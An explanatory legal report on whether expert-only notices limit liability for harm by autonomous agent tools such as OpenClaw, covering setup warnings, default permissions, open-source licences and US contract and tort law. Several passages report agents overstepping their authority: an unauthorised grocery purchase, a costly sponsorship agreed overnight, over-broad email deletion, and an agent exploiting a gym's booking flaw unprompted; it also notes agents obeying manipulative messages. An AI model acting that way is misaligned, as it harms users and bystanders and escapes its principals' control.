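# Expert-only disclaimers and liability for harm by autonomous agent tools

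## Agent tools, expert-only notices and the basic legal terms

An AI agent tool is software that lets an AI model act on a computer or an online account, for example by running commands, sending messages or deleting files. Some developers release such tools with an expert-only notice, a statement that only people with technical knowledge should run them. People without that knowledge install them anyway. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, is the main real-world example. When such a tool destroys someone's data or interrupts someone's business, the parties will argue over whether the notice changes who pays.

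Whether an expert-only notice limits liability for harm by an agent tool depends mostly on contract law and tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as careless driving. American tort law is largely state law that judges developed case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). The same notice may therefore have different legal effects in different states. The European Union has its own product liability rules, and legislatures in both the United States and the EU have begun to write rules specifically for AI.

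### What an agent tool does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares two requests. A user who asks a model to draft an email still decides whether to send it. If a user tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking without anyone checking the steps in between.

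Systems that only produce text can already do harm, for instance through invented facts or defamation. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that the passivity of these systems limits the harm, because a human has to read the output and act on it. An agent tool can act on its own output without a human reading it first.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools for taking action. The definition appears in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers only systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously.

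How much a tool can change depends on its permissions. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a report on a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools by whether they can only read or can also write, and by whether they work in a trusted environment or an untrusted one such as the open internet. A research assistant may only read web pages, while software that operates a whole computer can write almost anywhere and also takes in material from strangers. The workshop participants also proposed sorting actions by whether they can be reversed. This may be the most useful distinction for liability, because a user can ignore a bad summary but may be unable to restore a deleted folder.

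The known incidents range from trivial to expensive. Haykel (2025) recounts in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* how Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs. The reporter had logged the agent into his grocery account but had not authorised it to buy anything by itself, and OpenAI had built in a safeguard against unapproved purchases. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros.

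Nobody had hacked either agent. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, gave NIST an even plainer example. A user asks an agent to delete emails from last month and from one person, meaning only the messages that meet both conditions, and the agent deletes every message that meets either. Anthropic calls this "a failure where nothing malfunctioned". To guard against it, the user has to know beforehand which access to withhold and which actions should require approval. That is a fair reason to want expert users, but it does not help the people who receive the agent's messages and bookings and never saw a notice.

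### The parties

The word "agent" can mislead, because in law an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and can face penalties for overstepping. Riedl and Desai stress that software neither agrees to act for anyone nor faces penalties. Responsibility therefore has to rest with the people and organisations around the tool, possibly six parties in all.

The model provider is the company that supplies the AI model. The developer, who may be a person, a foundation or a company, writes and releases the agent tool that calls on the model. Add-on authors publish extra capabilities, usually under names such as "skills" or "plugins". A distributor hosts the tool, bundles it with something else or installs it for others. The user runs the tool and gives it access to accounts and files. A bystander is someone harmed by the agent who neither installed it nor accepted any terms.

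One company can hold several of these positions, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes of AI supply chains in general. Anthropic points out that if an add-on runs on its author's own server, the author can change its behaviour after the user has approved it, whereas a copy on the user's machine stays at a version the user can inspect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture of the system, which makes it hard to establish who could have prevented a given loss.

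The names for these parties vary between sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* uses "developer" for the organisation that trains the model, here called the model provider. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out, the EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. The developer of an agent tool will often be a system provider under the Act. A deployer uses the system "under its authority", but *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which applies the Act's roles to recorded AI incidents, puts personal, non-professional use in a separate category. So a private person who runs an agent at home is a "user" in the ordinary sense without necessarily having a deployer's duties.

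*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that agreed terms transfer responsibility for safe usage to the end user and leave the provider responsible only for serious bugs. That view favors a developer who posts an expert-only notice. Even if it is right about users, it depends on agreement, so it does not extend to bystanders, who have not agreed to any terms.

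### Four functions of one notice

A developer may use the same few lines of a disclaimer to attempt four different things, each with its own legal effect.

A sentence such as "This software comes as is, with no promise that it works" is a warranty disclaimer. American sales law reads certain promises into a sale unless the parties opt out, as the lawyer Kyle Mitchell explains in *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a commentary on the most popular open-source licence. A merchant implicitly promises that goods are of at least average quality and fit for their ordinary purposes. A seller who knows that the buyer is relying on them to supply goods for a particular purpose implicitly promises that the goods will suit it. In New York, the words "as is" normally remove both promises (New York State Senate, *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, 2014). Lawyers still dispute whether a free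 public licence is a contract at all and, to a lesser degree, whether software counts as "goods". Either way, the disclaimer only withdraws promises, so it does not defeat a claim that the developer was careless, which does not depend on a promise.

A liability exclusion is a term under which the authors will not pay for any damage, on any legal ground. It is meant to reach much further than a warranty disclaimer. The MIT License has one directly after its warranty disclaimer, covering claims "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". Farnsworth explains in *The Economic Loss Rule* that the duty not to injure someone exists independently of any contract with that person and survives it, unless the contract contains an explicit and enforceable disclaimer. An explicit exclusion can therefore still fail if a statute bars it or a court refuses to enforce it.

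A warning describes a danger and a way to avoid it, as in "This tool can delete files permanently, so back them up first." A clear warning can help defeat a claim that the developer failed to warn, and it may shift some of the blame to a user who ignored it. It does not require the reader to give up any right to sue, and it cannot help people who never see it.

Finally, "Only for people who are comfortable with a command line" defines the intended user. It does not withdraw a promise, exclude liability or identify a danger. A novice who reads it learns that she is not the expected audience, but not that her files are at risk. The sentence matters legally mainly as evidence of whom the developer had in mind when choosing the settings and warnings, and other evidence, such as download pages aimed at beginners, can outweigh it.

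Real notices mix these four tasks. "Experts only, use at your own risk" identifies an audience and hints at an exclusion of liability, but names no danger. Such a notice is best assessed one task at a time, since it may succeed at one and fail at the other three.

### The basic legal terms

A contract is an agreement that the law will enforce between the people who made it. If a customer pays a hosting company for nightly backups and the company makes none, the customer can sue the company for breaking its promise, but someone outside the agreement usually cannot.

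Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, and it can arise without any agreement between the parties. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone and causes a fatal collision. The claimant (the person suing) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the claimant suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated that sort of injury.

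Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. In Farnsworth's example, if a toaster explodes, anyone it injures can recover from the seller. The main American form is product liability. Under section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that most states have followed on this point, the seller is liable even after taking "all possible care", and even to someone who never bought anything from it. CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the text. Claims over free software face a threshold problem because the claimant must generally show that the defendant was a commercial seller of a product, and Haykel notes that American courts have typically treated standalone code as a service. He doubts that courts should continue to do so once software acts by itself.

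A product claim needs a defect, and two kinds matter for agent tools. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its danger, such as a space heater that keeps running after it falls over when a cheap cut-off switch would have stopped it. A product has a warning defect if adequate instructions or warnings would have reduced its danger, such as a drain cleaner whose label does not mention that it gives off poisonous gas on contact with bleach. The later *Restatement (Third)*, also in the CALI chapter, adds that the omission must leave the product "not reasonably safe", and ties both tests to the "foreseeable risks of harm". An expert-only label is therefore not decisive, because a developer can foresee that novices will use the tool anyway.

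Pure economic loss is lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. For example, if a trucker destroys a low bridge and a restaurant on the far side loses customers, the restaurant generally cannot recover from the trucker. The Supreme Court of California reached the same result in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a four-month leak from a gas storage site led to the relocation of about 15,000 people. Local businesses sued for lost income without alleging injury or property damage. The court held that the gas company owed them no duty in negligence, partly because it saw no workable way to limit who could claim. The main exception in California is a "special relationship", where the defendant carelessly carried out a transaction meant to benefit the claimant. Farnsworth accepts the result in the restaurant's case but warns against turning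 such holdings into a general rule against recovering money losses, because there are too many exceptions.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer gives away an agent tool under the MIT License, with an expert-only notice. A hosting company, which is the distributor, sells a service that sets the tool up in one click. A woman with no technical training pays for the service, clicks past the notice and leaves every setting at its default. The agent deletes some of her files, which cost $8,000 to restore. It also disables the booking system of a nearby shop, which costs the shop $40,000. No hacker or add-on is involved.

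The woman is the user and the shop is the bystander. The shop bears $40,000 of the $48,000 loss, though it accepted no terms and saw no notice. The woman paid the hosting company but not the developer, which matters in deciding who counts as a commercial seller.

Someone judging the notice in this case would do best to start with what it said and what sort of people actually used the tool. The next step is to check whom the licence and the hosting company's terms bind. The woman's loss has to be considered separately from the shop's, because terms that bind her may not bind the shop. The questions after that are whether a safer design would have prevented the damage and whether the developer could still treat its users as experts. European product liability rules may change the result, and so may the newer American statutes and bills on AI. Anyone dividing the loss among developer, distributor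 and user, or deciding which built-in limits would have done more good than the notice, needs those answers first.

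## Establish what the notice said and who used the tool

The wording of an expert-only notice and the tool's audience can both change quickly. OpenClaw's developers rewrote their warning several times in the tool's first year while making it much easier to install, so the evidence only makes sense in date order.

Notices like this are older than OpenClaw. Auto-GPT, an open-source agent that became popular in the spring of 2023, had a disclaimer in its README, the introductory file on a project's code page. Its developers called the agent experimental, supplied it "as-is" without warranty, and asked users to accept all risks, including data loss and system failure. The text combined a warranty disclaimer, a liability exclusion and a short warning. Unlike OpenClaw's developers, Auto-GPT's did not try to limit who should run the program.

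### OpenClaw's names and owners

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. The program runs on the user's own computer, relies on an AI model such as Claude or GPT, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram. Steinberger renamed it Clawdis in December, Clawdbot on 2 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and OpenClaw three days later. The name in a warning can help date it, so a screenshot of one about "Clawdbot" probably comes from January 2026.

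The developer changed too. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. According to TechSpot, the project moved to the foundation in July. OpenClaw's README of 30 August names the OpenClaw Foundation as copyright holder under the MIT licence and lists OpenAI, GitHub and NVIDIA among the project's sponsors. A claim over an agent installed in January would therefore probably be brought first against Steinberger, and a claim over one installed in September against the foundation.

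The version number matters as much as the date, because two people who installed OpenClaw in the same month may have seen different screens. The tool shipped 106 releases in 230 days before the two-month pause that led to version 2.0.

### The setup warning and its revisions

OpenClaw's main notice appears in the setup wizard, a series of questions that a new user answers before the agent starts work. Copies of the project's code repository contain successive versions of the notice.

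A January 2026 entry in Clawdbot's *docs* records the most important change. The old text described agents that could run commands, read and write files, and act through any tool the user enabled. It advised people "new to this" to start with the sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, and to grant as few permissions as possible, but it did not turn anyone away. These precautions would limit the damage if someone tricked the agent or it made a mistake.

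The developers replaced this with a blunter text to "strengthen" the warning, as they put it in their changelog. They called the tool "a hobby project and still in beta" with "sharp edges". The central sentence was "If you're not comfortable with basic security and access control, don't run Clawdbot." They followed it with a list of recommended settings and two commands for checking the installation's security.

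The new text defined the intended user more precisely but described the danger less fully. It no longer mentioned that the agent could write files or make mistakes of its own, only that the agent could "read files and run actions". The only cause of harm it gave was a "bad prompt" that tricks the agent. If the woman in the invented case had seen this wording, her lawyer could argue that it left out what happened to her, since nobody tricked her agent. The developer would reply that "run actions" and "sharp edges" cover accidental deletion. A programmer might read them that way, but a novice could easily miss that meaning.

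The next line offered a way around the restriction by advising users to ask someone experienced for help before enabling tools or connecting the agent to the internet. A customer who pays a hosting company to set everything up could reasonably think she has followed that advice.

Around late February, OpenClaw raised the standard from "basic security" to "security hardening", which means closing off ways to attack a system. The same edit changed the question at the end of the warning. Before the edit, users had to confirm the statement "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky", with "no" preselected. Afterwards, they confirmed that the tool was "personal-by-default" and that shared use required "lock-down". The dangers still appeared higher up on the screen, but someone running the agent alone now answered a question about sharing it with others.

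By July the user was again asked about risk. OpenClaw's *Onboarding reference* describes a prompt to confirm that agents are powerful and that full system access is risky. A "yes" given in March may therefore prove something different from one given in July.

Some users may never have seen the warning. Anyone who installs OpenClaw by script, without answering questions, must add the option "--accept-risk". In a copy of OpenClaw's setup code, this option skips both the warning and the confirmation. A hosting company that installs the tool for thousands of customers would naturally use a script, and its customers would then see only what the company chose to show them. The wizard also saves the time of acceptance, but that doesn't show whether the customer or the company's script accepted the risk.

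The wording changed again in version 2.0, which the foundation released on 30 August 2026 under the formal name v2026.8.1. The setup notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* include the entry "Clarify onboarding security guidance in plain language" but don't give the new text, so the notice may no longer contain the words "hobby project". For an installation after that date, the only reliable evidence of what the notice said is the release's code or a screenshot of the setup.

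The README of 30 August has no expert-only wording. It describes a personal assistant "designed for a single operator", gives a one-line installation command, and links to security guides. Someone who reads only that page before installing would not learn that the project had ever told inexperienced people not to use it.

A user who sees the warning may still not understand it. *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)*, a post on a Chinese site for programmers, describes how its writer ran the setup command, saw the warning in English and asked an AI to explain it. The difficulty may have been the language or the subject matter, but either would matter if a developer claimed that the warning was clear.

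### Remarks by Steinberger and a maintainer

Two other warnings appeared outside the software. In January 2026 a maintainer known as Shadow wrote on Discord, a chat service, that if you can't run a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". Steinberger also advised non-technical people not to install it.

These remarks are plainer than the setup warning, because a novice knows whether she can use a command line but may not know whether she understands "access control". They are weak as notices, since most users would never have seen them, but they are better evidence of what the people behind OpenClaw believed. They help the developers by showing candour about the danger. They also suggest that the developers already knew people without technical skills were trying the tool, since there would otherwise have been little reason to address such people.

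### Signs of a wider audience

OpenClaw's popularity is easy to document, but it is harder to establish how many people used it and how skilled they were. GitHub, which hosts the code, lets visitors "star" a project to bookmark it and "fork" it to make their own copy. On 29 January, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported more than 85,000 stars and 11,500 forks. By 2 March there were 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks. People can star a project without installing it, and those with GitHub accounts are more technical than the general public. The figures show that the developer knew the tool had spread far beyond a circle of friends, but they are weak evidence of how many novices ran it.

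Tutorials are more direct evidence. In its tutorial, Codecademy, which teaches programming online, called the tool "accessible even for non-developers" because users control it in ordinary language, but assumed that readers were comfortable with a terminal, the window in which people type commands. Other businesses removed the need for a terminal. MyClaw's *OpenClaw Tutorial for Beginners in 2026* is written for people who "may feel a little nervous" about using OpenClaw on MyClaw's website for the first time. This third-party marketing shows that companies were selling to beginners in public, where OpenClaw's developers could see it, but it does not prove what the developers intended.

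Steinberger's own statements count for more. When he announced his move to OpenAI in February, he said his next mission was to build an agent that "even my mum can use". A claimant would quote this as proof of a mass-market aim. The developer's lawyer would point to the word "next", which implies that the existing product was not yet suitable for her. The remark is ambiguous on its own, and its weight depends on what the project did afterwards.

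In China, Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw, and local governments in several technology centres announced measures to build an industry around it. In March, the national authorities moved to restrict its use in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing risks including data leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. After that, a developer could hardly argue that accidental deletion was an unforeseeable kind of harm.

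The chipmaker NVIDIA promoted the tool in the same month at GTC, its annual conference. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat*, a critical blog post, quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying there that "every company in the world today" needs an OpenClaw strategy. Visitors could install the agent at an event called Build-A-Claw, but its terms were much more cautious than Huang's statement. NVIDIA supplied the demonstration "AS IS" and told participants to use a clean machine with no personal data, connect only test accounts, and remove the agent afterwards. Participants agreed that they were "solely responsible" for their configuration and for any data and accounts they connected. NVIDIA excluded responsibility for lost data and other harm "to the maximum extent permitted by law".

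The event terms also contain a better warning than OpenClaw's own setup text. They state that the agent could change or delete files, contact people and use online services, all "without explicit approval". They restrict which machine can be used, not who can use it, so a novice can comply by using an empty computer. That works for a demonstration but much less well at home, because OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life (Krebs on Security, 2026). NVIDIA also published a guide for people's own hardware, *Install a local-first AI agent*, which tells readers to read the security disclaimer, accept if they agree, and choose "Quick start (recommended)".

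The clearest evidence of a wider audience is the project's own announcement of version 2.0. OpenClaw began work on that version by simplifying installation. The setup now looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions already on the computer and leaves most configuration for later. In one simple example from the announcement, an agent watches a parent's inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a message when homework is due. In another example, the agent searches the user's email to find out which iPad they bought for their father, then sends the answer to their brother. The announcement also suggests sharing the agent with "your family or team". In its September notes for *v2026.9.1*, OpenClaw promised an even shorter setup for machines that already had access to an AI model.

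Those examples don't require users to understand security hardening. A developer may hope that parents who install such an agent will first learn about access control, but would have difficulty arguing in court that it expected them to.

A developer could fairly say that many users, perhaps most, were still experts. Krebs on Security described AI assistants of this kind as popular with developers and IT workers. TechSpot reported in August that excitement about OpenClaw had declined and that a smaller, more committed group remained. Some of the uses it listed, such as scheduled network scans, are technical, but others, such as inbox monitoring and flight comparisons, are not. Even an expert majority would not settle the matter, because a foreseeable minority of novices can still be large.

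### What OpenClaw did by default

Default settings determine what happens when a user accepts the notice and changes nothing. According to OpenClaw's security documentation of May 2026, the agent may run commands on the user's own machine without approval prompts if one trusted person operates it. The documentation calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". It adds that the project's security check may flag the setting, but as "a broad posture warning, not proof of a bug".

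Version 2.0 did not change this. A September copy of OpenClaw's *Security trust model* has the same default and almost the same sentence. The README of 30 August confirms that tools run directly on the user's machine unless the user configures sandboxing, and TechSpot also reported that the sandbox was off by default.

Version 2.0 did add finer controls. According to the security notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, each session can now have read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, and only administrators can choose full access. Existing sessions without such a setting keep their earlier behaviour. The restriction to administrators also does little to protect home users, who will usually be administrators themselves.

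Another default, the tool profile for new local installations, became more permissive. For a time the wizard assigned the "messaging" profile, which has a limited set of tools. By May 2026 OpenClaw assigned the "coding" profile, which includes the tools for handling files and running programs. The May security documentation gives cautious users a sample configuration that uses the "messaging" profile and blocks commands altogether. New users therefore started with broader access than the developers recommended for a hardened installation.

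The most recent documentation could mislead a novice. OpenClaw's *Security*, in a copy from 25 November 2026, begins by stating that the tool "ships with conservative defaults" and that users who keep them are "in good shape". The defaults it describes mostly control who can reach the agent. By default, the agent accepts connections only from the same computer, and on most chat services a stranger who messages it receives a code that the owner must approve. These settings do protect against intruders, but they do not limit what the agent does when its owner gives it a task and it makes a mistake, as happened in the invented case. A user who relies on this page could leave every setting alone and believe that she had been careful. Whether such defaults make the design defective is a separate question.

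### What the developers had heard

A developer who has received reports of a danger cannot easily call it unforeseeable. OpenClaw's May documentation lists types of security report that "get reported often" and that the project usually closes without action. These include reports of someone manipulating the agent with a cleverly worded message without getting past any other safeguard. The September version describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". GitLab, a platform for software developers, lists known OpenClaw vulnerabilities, including one that let a downloaded skill write files outside its intended folder.

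Most of these reports concern attackers, so they prove less about an agent that deletes files by mistake. Evidence about what users understand is more relevant. In Fortune (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in February that people could accidentally give OpenClaw more authority than they realise. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, noted that users may not know which data the agent will access or disclose. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a post on a personal blog, argues that the tool is aimed at non-technical users but needs someone comfortable managing servers. It adds that people who can follow the installation steps often cannot judge the security consequences. This is one writer's opinion, but it identifies a weakness in any notice that uses command-line skill as its test of expertise.

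Harm to outsiders was public knowledge by August 2026 at the latest. TechSpot reported that an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to jump the queue without being told to.

### Evidence to collect

In a dispute, other people will hold most of the evidence. In the invented case, the woman has her computer and receipts, the hosting company has the installation logs, and the developer has the complaints. The shop has almost no evidence and will need documents from all three. The checklist below applies to any agent tool with an expert-only notice.

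- Notice text and timing. Take the wording from the release that the user installed, because the current website may differ. Find out whether it appeared before or after payment, in which language, and who accepted it. OpenClaw's configuration file stores the time of acceptance and the version that last ran the setup.
- Marketing. Save dated copies of announcements, download pages and tutorials. Keep the developer's own statements apart from those of distributors and commentators, and note whether the developer knew of the others or encouraged them.
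- Ease of installation. Repeat the installation on an empty computer with the same version, and record each step that would have stopped a person without technical knowledge. If a distributor did the work, record what remained for the customer to do.
- Defaults. Copy the settings as they stood when the harm occurred, before anyone repairs or updates the tool, and compare them with a fresh installation to see who changed what. The agent's saved conversations can show which commands it ran and whether it asked first.
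- Complaints received. Search the public issue tracker, security reports and the distributor's support messages for earlier cases of the same harm. Ten reports of mistaken deletion would help the woman more than a hundred reports of hacking.
- What the developer knew about its users. Look for surveys, usage statistics, beginners' questions in support channels, and internal discussion of each change to the notice. If the developers strengthened the warning because novices were getting into trouble, that discussion would be the most direct proof that they expected novices to keep coming.

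## Read the licence and the terms of service

Someone who installs a free agent tool may face several legal texts: the open-source licence, the expert-only notice, and the terms of whoever hosts the tool, supplies the AI model or holds an account that the agent can access. These texts protect different people, and some are not agreements. The licence is the best place to start because it contains the developer's broadest protection.

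### The closing paragraph of the MIT licence

OpenClaw's developers use the MIT licence, which is only 171 words long. The reference copy is *The MIT License*, published by the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that decides which licences count as open source. The last two sentences of the licence contain the developer's protection.

The first is the warranty disclaimer, in which the developer withdraws the implied promises of quality and fitness. The developer also withdraws any promise of "noninfringement", which would mean that the code doesn't violate anyone else's intellectual property rights. That promise is irrelevant to deleted files.

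The second sentence is the liability exclusion, and each part of it affects how far the protection reaches.

- "The authors or copyright holders" are the people it protects. For OpenClaw that means Steinberger, the other contributors and now the foundation. A hosting company that merely installs the code is neither an author nor a copyright holder, so it needs protection from its own terms.
- "Any claim, damages or other liability" sets the amount at zero. Commercial licences more often cap liability at some multiple of the fees paid, according to *The MIT License, Line by Line*.
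- "Contract, tort or otherwise" extends the exclusion to carelessness. Without the word "tort", courts sometimes read such a clause as covering only broken promises.
- "Arising from, out of or in connection with the software" covers almost any loss that involves the program, including a file that an agent deletes by mistake.

The third part has a weakness because it does not use the word "negligence". In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), New York's highest court let an injured student parachutist sue his school, although he had signed a broad release, because the release did not make it plain that he was giving up claims for the school's own carelessness. A claimant in New York could make the same argument about "tort or otherwise". The developer would answer that the phrase is plain enough because a tort claim is usually a claim for negligence. Courts generally read exclusions against the party they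 protect, so the claimant has a respectable argument, but it might not succeed.

### How Apache 2.0 and GPL version 3 differ

Two other common licences deal with the same risks at greater length. The *Apache License 2.0*, as listed in SPDX's catalogue of standard licence texts, disclaims warranties in section 7 and makes the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether the software is appropriate. This is closer to an expert-only notice than anything in the MIT text, but it sets no test of skill.

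Section 8 expressly excludes liability for negligence and for losses such as work stoppage and computer failure. It makes an exception where the law requires liability, and gives "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as the example. Gross negligence, such as ignoring a known danger that would have been easy to prevent, is much more serious than an ordinary mistake.

Under section 9, a distributor of Apache-licensed software may charge for a warranty or for accepting liability, but only on their own behalf. They must also indemnify the other contributors, which means covering any liability those contributors incur because of the distributor's promise. The drafters of the GPL once worried about how far this indemnity went. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) reported that the Apache foundation understood it to cover only liability resulting directly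 from that promise.

Suppose the hosting company in the invented case had advertised its service as "safe for beginners, or we pay". If the tool had an Apache licence, the developer could ask the company to cover a claim caused by this promise. But it has an MIT licence, which contains no such rule, so the developer would need a separate agreement or a general legal right to contribution.

The GPL is a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. In GNU's hosted copy of version 3, section 15 puts the "entire risk as to the quality and performance" on the user, including the cost of repairs. Section 16 excludes damages, including those for "loss of data", so it fits the woman's loss better than the MIT licence's general wording. Under section 17, a court that cannot apply these clauses as written should apply the local law closest to a complete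 waiver, unless a warranty or an assumption of liability comes with a copy in return for a fee.

| Licence | Whom the exclusion protects | Whose claims it mentions | Allowance for mandatory law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Authors and copyright holders | Any claim, with no claimant named | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Contributors | Claims by "You", the licensee | Yes, with deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples |
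| GPL version 3 | Copyright holders and anyone who modifies or passes on the program as permitted | Claims by "you", the licensee | Yes, with a request for the nearest lawful substitute |

A licence cannot take away the rights of a bystander who never accepted it, even with the MIT wording, which looks broadest because it names no claimant. The hosting company would do best under the GPL, which protects people who pass the program on. That protection might not help a company that runs the agent on its own servers, because use over a network does not count as passing on a copy under the GPL.

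### Whether someone who only runs the program has agreed to anything

A licence is a permission. Copyright law lets an author stop others from copying a program, and the licence is the author's promise not to stop them. A contract also needs both sides to agree, and under American and English law each side must normally give something in exchange.

It is unsettled whether a public licence is a contract. This matters because a user who receives only a bare permission makes no promise to the developer. The MIT licence's conditions concern keeping the copyright and licence notices with copies of the software. The disclaimer is not one of these conditions, so a user who sues the developer does not lose the right to run the program. If there is no contract, the developer can still point to the disclaimer as a notice of the terms on which he offered the software, but he has to show that a notice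 alone can defeat a negligence claim.

Under section 9 of the GPL, nobody has to accept the licence "in order to receive or run a copy of the Program". People accept it by modifying or distributing the program, since they would otherwise infringe copyright. On that wording, a home user who only runs a GPL-licensed agent has not agreed to the licence. The MIT licence has no equivalent sentence, so it is arguable whether someone who only runs MIT-licensed software has agreed to its terms.

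American courts have found open-source licences enforceable, mostly against businesses that copied code. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence could be enforceable conditions of copyright permission. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal court in California let a developer pursue a contract claim under the GPL against a company that had built the developer's code into its own products. Those defendants had distributed software and had reason to know the terms, so their position differs from that of a person who pastes one installation command into a terminal.

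*Specht v. Netscape* (2002) is closer to her situation. Users had downloaded a free program by clicking a button, and the page's mention of the licence terms was visible only if they scrolled down. The appeals court held that they had not agreed to those terms. A licence file in a code repository, which the user never has to open, is at least as easy to miss.

A setup prompt is harder to miss. An OpenClaw user who answered "yes" to "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky" deliberately acknowledged a danger, but she didn't promise not to sue. The developer would also have to explain what she received in return, since the MIT licence had already given her permission to use the program. Her answer is therefore better evidence that she was warned than that she agreed to a contract.

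In the invented case, the woman's clearest agreement is with the hosting company, which she paid. The MIT licence grants permission to "any person obtaining a copy" of the software. If her agent runs entirely on the company's servers, she may never have obtained a copy, so she may not be a licensee.

### Why the expert-only rule sits outside the licence

If a developer wrote "only experts may run this program" into the licence, the licence would no longer be open source. Criterion 5 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids discrimination "against any person or group of persons", which includes novices. Criterion 6 forbids restrictions on fields of use, so a rule against using the agent for household accounts would also disqualify the licence.

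The Initiative's note on criterion 5 of the Definition allows a licence to warn people about export restrictions and remind them to obey the law, but not to include those restrictions itself. An expert-only notice can similarly serve as advice alongside a licence that lets anyone use the tool.

Developers have tried adding their own rules to standard licences. The JSON licence is the MIT text plus the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil", and Mitchell calls it the "canonical horrible, no good, very bad example" of customising a licence. An experts-only clause would be only slightly easier to apply, because nobody has defined how much a user must know. The GPL lets recipients remove any further restriction that someone adds to a GPL-licensed program.

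A novice who ignores the notice does not breach the MIT licence, because the notice is only advice. A court could reduce her compensation if it finds she was careless, but the developer cannot sue her for unlicensed use.

Distributors may remove the expert-only notice before the software reaches the user. Anyone who distributes copies of MIT-licensed software must include the licence text, including its disclaimer. The licence does not require them to keep a warning from the setup wizard, and it allows them to edit the code to remove it. A hosting company can therefore comply fully with the licence while its customers never see the notice. A developer who wants distributors to show it needs a separate contract with them, perhaps in return for the right to use the project's name or logo.

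The Initiative aimed Criterion 10 at licences that require a click or similar gesture to form a contract, because software is also distributed on discs, through mirror sites and to systems with no screen. A program may still show a confirmation prompt, as OpenClaw does, but the developer cannot make that click a condition of the open-source licence, where it would have been most useful as proof of agreement.

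GPL version 3 has special rules for consumer products that contain GPL-licensed software. Critics of a draft suggested that a manufacturer could escape those rules by labelling a device as professional. The Free Software Foundation rejected this, because the test was how people generally used that type of product. It drew on three decades of American decisions about consumer warranties, under which doubtful cases count as consumer products. Those rules do not determine who is liable for a deleted file, but they are an example of courts and regulators giving ordinary use more weight than a label.

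### Limits under American contract law

Even a user who has agreed to a clause may not be bound by all of it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on sales of goods. Section 2-316 lets a seller exclude implied warranties, but a written exclusion of the warranty of ordinary quality must mention merchantability and be conspicuous enough that a reasonable person would notice it. Capital letters alone do not guarantee this. The words "as is" normally exclude implied warranties too, but some states are stricter. Massachusetts, for example, generally refuses to enforce these exclusions in sales of consumer goods.

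Section 2-719 lets a seller limit what the buyer can recover, including compensation for knock-on losses such as lost business, unless the limit is unconscionable. For consumer goods, a clause that excludes compensation for such losses when someone is physically injured is presumed unconscionable, but a clause that excludes commercial loss is not. If the contract offers only one remedy, such as repair, and that remedy proves useless, the buyer can claim the ordinary remedies.

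These rules may not help the woman much. A sale requires a price, and she paid the developer nothing, so there may be no implied warranty for the developer to exclude. She did pay the hosting company, but a court might treat its product as a service and apply different law.

Unconscionability also applies to contracts other than sales. A court usually looks for unfairness both in how the parties made the agreement and in its terms. If a service for beginners uses a small-print clause to deny all compensation for lost files, a court could find both kinds of unfairness. The developer's exclusion is harder to call unfair, because the developer charged nothing and published the terms openly.

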